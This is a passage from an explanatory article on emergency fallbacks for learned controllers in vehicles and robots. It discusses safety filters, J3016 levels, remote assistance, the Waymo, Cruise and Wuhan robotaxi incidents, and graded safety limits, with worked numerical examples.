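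Some researchers accept the dependence and keep the filter on permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies train with the same filter they will use in deployment and learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy performed worse, and was slightly less safe, if it had not trained through its filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not reduce performance if it is permissive enough. Others aim to remove the filter after training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a humanoid robot whose policy was trained with a filter climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without it.

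A permanent filter is a reasonable choice if it keeps working in the emergency, but a shared sensor fault or a violent push can disable it. A policy that has always relied on the filter must then handle both the emergency and the loss of the filter without having been trained on either alone. Testing with the filter switched off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, reveals this weakness before an accident happens.

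### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its flight controller, the Honeywell MH-96, adjusted itself in flight. It had the same purpose as online adaptation, though it had no neural network or training data. Control surfaces have much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so the controller has to react less strongly as the aircraft descends. The MH-96 changed the strength of its reaction, called the gain, according to how the aircraft responded.

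Other causes started the emergency. According to NASA's account, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls and distracted Adams. Near the top of the flight, at 266,000 feet (81 km), the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams apparently misread an instrument that could show either roll or sideways motion, and turned the aircraft further off heading. The control room had no heading display to reveal the error. The X-15 then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.

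Adams came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet (36 km), upside down and diving, but in principle high enough to pull out. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which kept it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently until the forces exceeded 15 g and broke it apart. The accident board attributed the loss of control to the misread instrument, distraction and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the adaptive controller.

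The MH-96 therefore did not cause the spin, but it prevented recovery afterwards. It adapted to the aircraft's response, and in the emergency its own oscillation had become part of that response. A learned controller that infers grip or motor power from recent history could make the same kind of error, because its own violent commands affect that history. Fixed bounds, like those on RAYA's weights, limit how far the controller can adapt, but a value within the bounds can still be wrong for the current conditions.

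## View five: stop and call for human help

Unlike the X-15 that Michael Adams flew, a car can stop partway through a trip and wait for advice. Supporters of the fifth view want it to stop whenever its controller can no longer continue the trip safely. The energy a moving car can release in a crash grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of that energy and stopping removes all of it. Stopping also prevents an error in the learned model from steering the car into anyone.

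Stopping also gives a person time to judge a situation that no rule covers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016, gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote worker sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A simple radar monitor would also have braked for the bag but could not have identified it as harmless.

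### Who performs the fallback

J3016, the standard that divides driving automation into six levels, uses "fallback" to mean the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person can respond by driving on or by stopping safely, while an automated system has to reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

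| Level | Who drives normally | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | The driver, while the system controls either steering or speed | The driver |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road | The driver |
| 3 | The system, under limited conditions | A person who must be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | The system, under limited conditions | The system |
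| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

At level 3, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the person to take over. If nobody responds, some vehicles come to a controlled stop in their path. J3016 classifies this stop as a function of the vehicle, not the driving system, because it must also work when the driving system is completely disabled. At level 4, the passengers can be asleep because the system does not rely on them to take over.

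The levels describe what each party is supposed to do, not how well it performs. They also don't require the fallback to be a separate controller, so a level 4 car could rely on the same learned components in an emergency as in normal driving.

### From the fault to the parked car

For a driverless vehicle, the procedure has five steps:

1. The system detects that the trip cannot or should not continue, for instance because a sensor has failed or the weather is outside its design limits.
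2. It chooses where to stop.
3. It drives there, stops and switches on its hazard lights.
4. It contacts remote staff, who can also call the emergency services.
5. The staff help the car to continue, or a crew drives or tows it away.

The second step involves a trade-off between stopping quickly and getting out of traffic. The car in the running example can stop in its lane within 26.25 m. If it pulls over while braking gently at 2 m/s², it travels about 56 m and takes 7.5 s. During that time it needs working sensors and a clear path to the side of the road. Pulling over can also do harm, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind or block the road.

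J3016 accepts either kind of stop, depending on the fault and the surroundings. Stanford CIS (2022), a law-school research centre, published a proposal to make this stricter by separating the *attainable* minimal risk condition from the *expected* one. The attainable condition is the best the system can achieve in its present state, while the expected condition is the best a fully working system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

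If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the hard shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both definitions. If hitting a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may also be the best the system can do, but the car itself could still have been driven to the shoulder, so under the proposal the driving system has failed. Without such a minimum, a system that can only ever stop in its lane would qualify for level 4, because it always achieves what it is capable of.

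### Advice and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, but the vehicle still drives itself. The person might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around roadworks. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance in real time.

Remote driving depends much more on the connection. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) explains that a remote driver cannot feel the car's speed, its acceleration or the slope of the road, and cannot drive at all without reliable video. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 ms to its US centres and 250 ms to those abroad. For remote driving over such a link, the image would have to travel one way and the command the other, so a car at 15 m/s would cover 4.5 to 7.5 m before responding, not counting the driver's reaction time. The same delay hardly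 matters for a stopped car waiting for advice.

Companies therefore restrict remote driving or rule it out. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) summarises the answers. Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), and describes it in its letter as a last resort that can begin only when the car is stationary. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless lorries do not permit it. If nobody answers a lorry's request for advice, it is meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway.

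Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's letter to the senator says that advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request, that the car resolves most requests itself before anyone answers, and that it handles collision avoidance on its own. Remote assistance therefore cannot help in the half-second after a pedestrian steps out, but it becomes useful once the car can wait for an answer.

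All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But according to the senator's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A remote assistant can correct the car's errors only if the car sometimes puts the person's answer ahead of its own forecast, which means it can also follow a wrong answer.

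### A person in the driving seat

At level 3, the person who helps is already in the car but may be reading or watching a film. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long such people need to take over. It measures takeover time from the system's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 s, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. In data from four manufacturers, the average across 1,143 takeovers was 1.14 s.

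Suppose the car holds its speed of 15 m/s until the driver brakes at 6 m/s². With a takeover time of 2.72 s, it needs about 60 m to stop, more than twice as far as with the automatic fallback. With a takeover time of 19.79 s, it would travel almost 300 m before the driver braked.

The average takeover time also hides the slowest drivers. If nine drivers take 2 s and the tenth takes 9 s, the mean is 2.7 s, but a system that allows 3 s gives one driver in ten too little time. Liang and colleagues report that real takeover times are skewed in this way. Allowing everyone much longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a margin.

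Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. In Tempe, the alert to the safety operator sounded 0.2 s before impact.

A fast response may still be a poor one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of a takeover also depends on how well the driver has understood the situation. Someone who grabs the wheel after one second may steer towards a car they have not yet noticed. A remote assistant advising a stationary car has more time to look, if one is free to answer.

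### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and police had to direct traffic. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

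The cars already had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the event, explains that it introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

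*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. The whole local fleet was smaller than that, so some cars must have stopped more than once, although some accounts give about the same figure as the number of stalled cars. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

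The mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended service that evening, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile signal, but Waymo blamed the backlog in an account published three days after the power cut. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may also have rejected the advice they received, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which a system that treats every request separately cannot work out.

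Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here, because the cars' software determined when they requested confirmation. Smith argues that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it can only wait in a live lane until a person answers, since it needs a human to complete its fallback.

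Waymo announced three changes after the power cut. It would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, improve its emergency plans with the city, and expand its training for first responders. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said that it could now message the whole fleet so that cars at dark signals would not need to request human help, and that it had created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would increase its capacity.

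### How the queue grows

Because Waymo has not published the number of requests or the staffing that night, the queue below is invented. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 s to answer a request. Together they clear c = 40 requests a minute. If a power cut raises the number of new requests to r = 60 a minute, then after t minutes the number of cars waiting is

> (r − c) · t,

and a car that joins the queue at that moment waits

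> (r − c) · t / c minutes.

After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them waits 7.5 minutes. Suppose the surge then ends and new requests fall to 30 a minute.

| Minutes since the power cut | New requests per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 100 | 2.5 min |
| 10 | 60 | 200 | 5 min |
| 15 | 60, then 30 | 300 | 7.5 min |
| 30 | 30 | 150 | 3.75 min |
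| 45 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The surge lasts 15 minutes, but the delays last 45, because new requests keep taking up some of the staff's capacity while they clear the backlog. In practice, the surge may also grow as waiting cars block the cars behind them, which then send their own requests. If the unfamiliar situation raises the time per answer from 30 to 45 s, the staff would clear fewer than 27 requests a minute, and the queue would keep growing even after the surge.

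The operator could keep pace with 30 staff on duty instead of 20, but they would have to be in place before the emergency, because ten more assistants can't be trained in 15 minutes. Sorting requests by urgency does not shorten the average wait, but it can let staff first help a car that is blocking an ambulance. Waymo's message to the fleet reduces the number of requests. If it makes half of them unnecessary, 30 a minute remain and no lasting queue forms.

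### When the whole fleet needs help

Twenty staff could seem like plenty on an ordinary day. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 50 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van or a blocked lane. The staff would then receive about 20 requests a minute, half of what they can handle. As long as the requests are independent, cars that ask more often than usual are largely offset by cars that ask less often, so more than 40 requests would arrive in only about one minute in 40,000. The staff would normally clear the excess in the next minute.

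Because of this balancing, a large fleet needs less spare capacity per car. For the same protection, a fleet of 100 cars, averaging two requests a minute, would need capacity for about ten, or five times its average, while the fleet of 1,000 needs only twice its average. But a power cut affects all the cars at once, so their requests no longer balance out. If each car asks for help every 17 minutes instead of every 50, the fleet of 1,000 makes about 60 requests a minute, which exceeds its capacity of about 40. The fleet of 100 would make about six, which it could still handle.

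The same event can also delay human help or cut it off. A power cut may disable mobile networks, and the traffic jam that traps the cars also delays the crews sent to retrieve them. During the San Francisco outage, the surge also slowed Waymo's replies on its hotline for first responders. Waymo has four remote-assistance centres that can take over from one another, which protects against the loss of one centre but not against a surge that exceeds their combined capacity.

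Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to obtain further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure that they can handle large-scale failures. An operator can also make fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are overloaded, as Zoox says it does. Waymo tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service only after robotaxis had stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, where one car blocked a junction. Shrinking the fleet works best in emergencies that can be forecast, and a substation fire cannot be.

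Remote staff can do little about some failures. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. A car with an empty battery needs a crew on site, and a crew takes much longer than 30 s per car.

Reducing the number of requests also has a drawback, because it returns the decision to the learned controller. A car that no longer requests help at an unlit traffic light has to recognise on its own whether a police officer is directing traffic, in which case the four-way-stop rule does not apply. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems at manually controlled junctions and closed motorway lanes, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

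## Is stopping always safe?

Most fallbacks for road vehicles, from the braking controller in Simplex to the minimal risk condition at level 4, end with the car stopped. These designs assume that a stopped car can stay where it is without breaking a limit. Other engineers hold that no resting condition is always safe and that the right fallback depends on what has just happened. For example, a car with a failed camera should usually get out of traffic, but a car that has just run someone over should not move.

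The safety proofs can make the assumption that stopping is safe look stronger than it is. A stopped car with its brakes on stays in the same state, so if it is in the safe set X, it remains there as long as X does not change. On a road, X changes as other drivers approach. Suppose a car has stopped on an elevated road, and a driver coming up behind at 30 m/s (108 km/h) first sees it from 100 m away. If that driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², stopping takes 45 + 75 = 120 m, and the driver hits the stopped car at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). On a street where traffic moves at 15 m/s, the same driver needs only about 41 m to stop.

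Robotaxis have caused trouble both by moving off after a stop and by staying where they stopped.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from a partly redacted investigation report that Cruise had commissioned.

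The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The pedestrian then entered the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

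| Seconds from impact | Speed of the Cruise car (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 22 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 28 | The software drops her track and afterwards recovers it only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 30 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | 31 | The software commands braking and steering |
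| 0 | 30 | The car hits her; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h (7.7 mph) |
| 5.8 | | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its learned predictor forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The forecast was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond to what came next. The forecast paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian then showed a possible collision, but the software did not take it into account. When she re-entered the car's lane, the car could still have avoided her. Stopping from 30 km/h in 6.6 m takes an average deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², or somewhat more to allow for the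 brakes' delay. The software sent its braking command half a second after she re-entered the lane, and the car had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

After the impact, the software's model of the scene was wrong. The collision detector relied on tracking data from just before the impact. By then the software had largely lost track of the pedestrian, and the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. The detector registered a side impact, although the pedestrian was under the front of the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The investigators found no failed hardware or software, so a monitor that checks only for broken components would have raised no alarm.

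The choice of fallback was a separate error. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the collision detector also selected the car's response, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. The design therefore already matched the fallback to the collision, and it failed because the car misjudged the collision. This is a serious problem for any attempt to tailor the fallback to the emergency, since a collision can blind the sensors needed to diagnose it.

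Cruise updated its collision detector and reported that, with the new software, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Koopman would also change the rule, so that a car waits briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects and does not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Under that rule, mistaking the impact for a side collision would have done much less harm.

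A short wait could have been enough, because remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. They saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in a delayed video and heard the bumps, but the car had begun to pull over 0.05 s after it stopped. There was also reason for caution, because the car had braked on the presumption that the unidentified obstacle might be a person. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the hasty pull-over.

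The drag ended because the software detected wheel slip, a much cruder signal than any camera image. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the software slowed the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. If the 950 systems in the recall had each driven 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

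Staying still would also have done some harm, because she was already under the car and needed rescuers to free her, but it was the least harmful option left. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is not necessarily the option with the least risk.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives a traffic officer's figure of 100 or more cars. The police recorded no injuries. However, Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from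 behind. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* gives a second-hand count of at least three accidents.

The passengers had to decide whether to get out. One, on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road, told Wang's outlet that the doors would open but the traffic was too heavy to get out. The passenger's calls to customer service went unanswered, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. According to an account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), another passenger's screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes, that passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent in less than twenty seconds and got out.

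Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China suspended new permits for such vehicles after the outage, but no official finding on the cause appears to have followed. The police's preliminary judgement was "system failure", and on 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. By early September the company had not disclosed a cause, according to FintecDaily. In late November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that the cars were doing road tests in one Wuhan district ahead of a phased return to commercial service, but it gave no cause either. Several outside experts suspect the link between the cars and Baidu's servers, but they have published no evidence from either.

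The outage is evidence about the resting condition, whatever caused it. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The passenger on the ring road said the car left the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded. If that is right, the car could still drive, at least by then. Under the stricter standard that Stanford CIS proposed, its driving system would have failed by stopping in the lane.

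A stop that is acceptable for one car may be unacceptable when a hundred cars stop at once. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) think the cars' "safe stop" may not have allowed for the effect of large-scale failures on traffic. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour approach a stopped car in its lane, and one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid it. Over two hours, the chance of a collision is about 2%. With 100 such cars, we should expect about two collisions. The resulting jams can also keep each car in the road for longer, as in the San Francisco power cut.

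### Machines that need something other than a stop

Stopping is often safe enough for a car, but for many other machines, stopping or losing power is itself an emergency.

| Machine | What happens if it stops or loses power | Resting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant | Heat builds up over minutes | Running on its ordinary controls |
| Robot arm with brakes | It holds its position, and anyone it has pinned | Stopped, clear of people |
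| Fixed-wing aircraft without thrust | It glides down | On the ground, at a suitable site |
| Quadcopter | It falls | On the ground |
| Walking robot | It falls over | Sitting or kneeling |

A cooling plant is the easiest case. A learned controller may adjust its pumps and chillers to save energy, but the ordinary controls, with their fixed temperature settings, can stay installed as a fallback that keeps the plant running. There is usually time to switch back to them. Suppose the servers in a data centre give off 1 MW of heat and the cooling loop holds 20 tonnes of water. If all cooling stopped, the water would warm by 1 °C about every 84 s, so a margin of 10 °C would last 14 minutes. Pausing an insulin pump likewise does little harm for minutes but can be dangerous over hours.

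A robot arm can usually stop and lock its joints. But if it has pinned someone's hand against a table, locked brakes keep the hand there, so the arm has to move to release the hand first. Like the Cruise car, the arm needs to detect what it is touching before it can choose correctly, although the correct choice for the car was to stay still to avoid further injury.

An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a place to land. Auto GCAS therefore ends its recovery with the aircraft still in flight, in the hope that the pilot is awake again. After an engine failure at a height of 1,000 m, a light aircraft that glides 9 m forward for every metre of height it loses can reach sites up to 9 km away in still air. At a gliding speed of 35 m/s, it loses about 230 m of height a minute, so a minute spent circling while the controller chooses a site reduces its range by about 2 km.

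A walking robot has far less time. If we model it as an upside-down pendulum with its weight 0.9 m above the ground, a small lean θ₀ grows after t seconds to

> θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t / 0.3).

An emergency stop that cuts the power works for an arm with brakes, but it would make a walking robot fall, possibly onto someone standing beside it. Without correction, a lean of 2° grows to 20° in about 0.9 s. The robot's fallback should therefore be to finish the current step and lower its body to a kneel, which requires working motors and a good estimate of its balance. If the emergency has disabled the motors or made the estimate unreliable, the robot can at best fall away from people.

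### Graded limits

Sometimes every remaining action breaks a limit. A yes-or-no limit then gives the controller no guidance, because slightly overloading a wing and crashing both count as unsafe.

Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, divide an aircraft's states into three regimes. The nominal regime is normal flight. The degraded regime is undesirable but tolerable for a short time, for instance because higher loads wear out components. The critical regime is forbidden. A penalty ℓ is zero in the nominal regime and positive outside it, and the total up to the moment of touchdown, τ, must stay within a budget Q:

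> J = ∫₀^τ ℓ(s, x(s)) ds ≤ Q.

The emergency landing envelope contains every state from which the aircraft can land within this budget without entering the critical regime, however the wind varies within assumed bounds. The aircraft must also be back in the nominal regime at touchdown.

The researchers computed this envelope for a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that had lost all thrust at a height of no more than 36 m. Airspeeds from 66 to 79 m/s were nominal, those outside that range but between 61 and 84 m/s were degraded, and anything beyond was critical. The aircraft had to touch down at a descent rate of no more than 0.91 m/s. The penalty rose towards 1 as the airspeed moved away from the nominal range, and a parameter λ set how steeply. With a very large λ, each second outside the nominal range adds about 1 to the total penalty, so a budget of 5 allows about five seconds there.

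At a height of 30 m with that budget, every state that allowed a safe landing was in the degraded regime. If the designers had treated the nominal limits as absolute, the envelope would have been empty at that height, and a safety filter would have found no acceptable plan even when the aircraft could still land safely.

Stricter penalties made the envelope smaller, so the researchers searched for the mildest penalty at which the envelope included no more than 35% of the degraded regime, and found a maximum safe height of 33.5 m. The simulation had only three state variables (airspeed, flight-path angle and height). Designers still have to choose a penalty that reflects real damage.

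Mballo and colleagues limit the total breach, but their method does not pick the least harmful landing. A controller could use the same penalty to pick it, by choosing the landing with the smallest J among those still possible. If even the critical regime is unavoidable, the designer also has to rank the limits, for example by putting injury to people first, damage to the machine second and traffic rules third.

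The ranking matters for cars too. Suppose a car can no longer stop in time for a pedestrian but can cross a solid line into an empty lane. Crossing the line breaks a traffic rule but hits nobody. A predictive filter with softened limits adds up all the violations in its plan, so unless the designer weights them differently, it penalises crossing the line by half a metre as much as intruding half a metre into the space the pedestrian occupies.

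An operator could apply the same kind of budget to a stopped car. Suppose the budget is 10 units, and each minute stopped uses 1 unit in a city lane and 20 in a lane of an elevated road. The car could wait ten minutes in the city but only 30 s on the elevated road before it had to move to the side. Moving while someone might be underneath the car would belong to the critical regime, so it would not be allowed however much of the budget remained.

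### What would settle it for a given machine

Whether a particular machine should stay where it has stopped depends on four quantities. Let r be the chance of harm per hour where it stands, r′ the smaller chance per hour at a better resting place, m the chance of causing harm on the way there, and t the number of hours until help arrives. Staying is safer if

> r · t < m + r′ · t, so t < m / (r − r′).

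In the traffic example above, r is 1% per hour, and we can treat r′ as zero. If the car has lost a sensor but can still see a clear path to the kerb, m might be 0.01%, and waiting is safer only if help arrives within 36 s. If the car has just hit something it cannot identify and there is a 5% chance that a person is underneath, waiting is safer for up to five hours. Even if r were ten times as high, that limit would be half an hour. Emergency crews reached the Cruise car in about eight minutes, after a bystander called them.

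This comparison counts every harm equally. A designer would give a dragged pedestrian more weight than a dented bumper, which strengthens the case for waiting after a collision. For the walking robot, r is so high that waiting is never an option, so the designer compares ways of lowering it to the ground.

Engineers can estimate r from records of collisions with broken-down vehicles on each type of road. Operators can measure t, but they have to include fleet-wide failures, when t may be hours instead of minutes. The value of m is the hardest to measure because it depends on how often the machine misjudges its situation just after an emergency. Cruise estimated that its fault might have caused only one dangerous collision in 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would be a slow and harmful way to find such an error. A developer could instead stage collisions with a dummy that ends up under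 the car and count how often the car tries to drive away.

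## Does the safety envelope still hold after the emergency has changed the situation?

A proof that a car can stop in time relies on a model of the car. Suppose a monitor assumes that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s², but the road turns to ice and they can deliver only 2 m/s². At 15 m/s, the distance the car needs to stop rises from 26.25 m to 7.5 + 56.25 = 63.75 m. If a stationary lorry is 40 m ahead, the monitor still calculates that the car has 13.75 m to spare, when it is almost 24 m short. A Simplex monitor would switch to the fallback only when the gap reached 27.75 m, and the car would hit the lorry at 12 m/s (43 km/h).

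Engineers disagree about how useful a safety proof is. Critics argue that emergencies tend to make the model behind the proof wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds when it is most needed. Defenders reply that the car can check the proof's assumptions while it drives.

Let σ be the car's actual mode and σ̂ the mode inferred by its software. The monitor checks whether the estimated state x̂ lies in the recoverable set R(σ̂), but safety depends on whether the true state x lies in R(σ). These conditions can disagree because the dynamics have changed, the state estimate is wrong, or the software has not detected a new limit. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a fundamental challenge and add that a fallback that relies on an inferred mode is only as reliable as the inference.

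### Changed dynamics

The simplest protection is a robust margin. Engineers compute the envelope for the weakest braking they expect. If they choose 2 m/s², the car is safe on the ice, but it also has to drive on dry roads as if they were icy. Where it can see only 26.25 m ahead, its maximum speed falls from 15 m/s to 9.3 m/s (33 km/h). The weakest possible braking is also hard to determine. If braking could fall to 1 m/s², the car would need 120 m to stop from 15 m/s.

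A smaller margin covers only likely errors. Suppose braking on ordinary roads averages 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². A car that ignores the weakest 2.5% of cases can assume about 5 m/s² and needs 29.9 m to stop, only 3.7 m more than before. But braking on the ice is eight standard deviations below the average, so this margin does not cover it.

The other approach is to estimate the available braking while driving. Suppose that ten times a second the car gets a reading m of the available braking, with a random error of 1 m/s². It updates its estimate â by moving it a fraction k of the way towards the reading:

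> â ← â + k(m − â).

A large k makes the estimate follow a change quickly but also passes on more random error. On a constant surface, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(k/(2 − k)) m/s², which is 0.33 for k = 0.2 and 0.58 for k = 0.5. The monitor subtracts two standard deviations from the estimate to allow for this error. The table shows what happens if the road turns to ice when the lorry is 60 m ahead, leaving out random errors on the ice.

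| Braking the monitor assumes | Room needed on a dry road | Result on the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 m/s² | 26.25 m | Hits the lorry at 12 m/s |
| Slow estimate (k = 0.2) | 28.6 m | Hits the lorry at 7.1 m/s |
| Fast estimate (k = 0.5) | 30.7 m | Hits the lorry at 5.2 m/s |
| Always 2 m/s² | 63.75 m | Stops, because it began to slow before the ice |

Estimating the available grip has little downside on dry roads and makes the crash much less severe, but it can't prevent the crash, because the car was already unrecoverable when it reached the ice. The example also makes estimation look more effective than it would be in practice, since gentle driving provides little information about grip.

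Some controllers combine the two approaches by widening their margin when a learned model is uncertain. In *Learning Agent-based Model Predictive Control for Holistic Vehicle Performance* (2026, first published in a journal in 2024), Zhong, Mehrizi and colleagues tested one on an electric car with a separate motor for each wheel. Their controller sets the difference in torque between the two rear wheels to keep the car stable. A second controller does the same for the front wheels, but the first doesn't receive its commands. The learned model therefore predicts the second controller's effect on the car, along with a standard deviation.

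In a simulation, the car swerved into the next lane and back (a double lane change) at about 65 km/h. The road surface had plenty of grip, so the unknown was the front controller. The learned part started with no data. The researchers limited the rear slip angle, which measures how far the rear of the car slides sideways, to 10°, and the turning rate to 50° per second.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
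| No learning | Exceeded both limits |
| Learning, with fixed limits | Exceeded both limits |
| Learning, with limits that tighten as uncertainty grows | Stayed within both limits |

The slip angle reached as much as 40° with the first two versions. Neither could predict what the front controller would do, so both commanded far more torque than the car needed. The third version's forecast was no better, but its large standard deviation tightened the limits in the plan for the next half-second.

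Zhong and colleagues describe this as guaranteed safety, but the optimiser may break the tightened limits, at a heavy penalty, so that it can always find a plan. They also leave a proof of stability to future work. In their tests on a physical car, which used repeated smooth steering movements, learning helped the car follow the intended turning rate, but these tests did not repeat the lane change without data.

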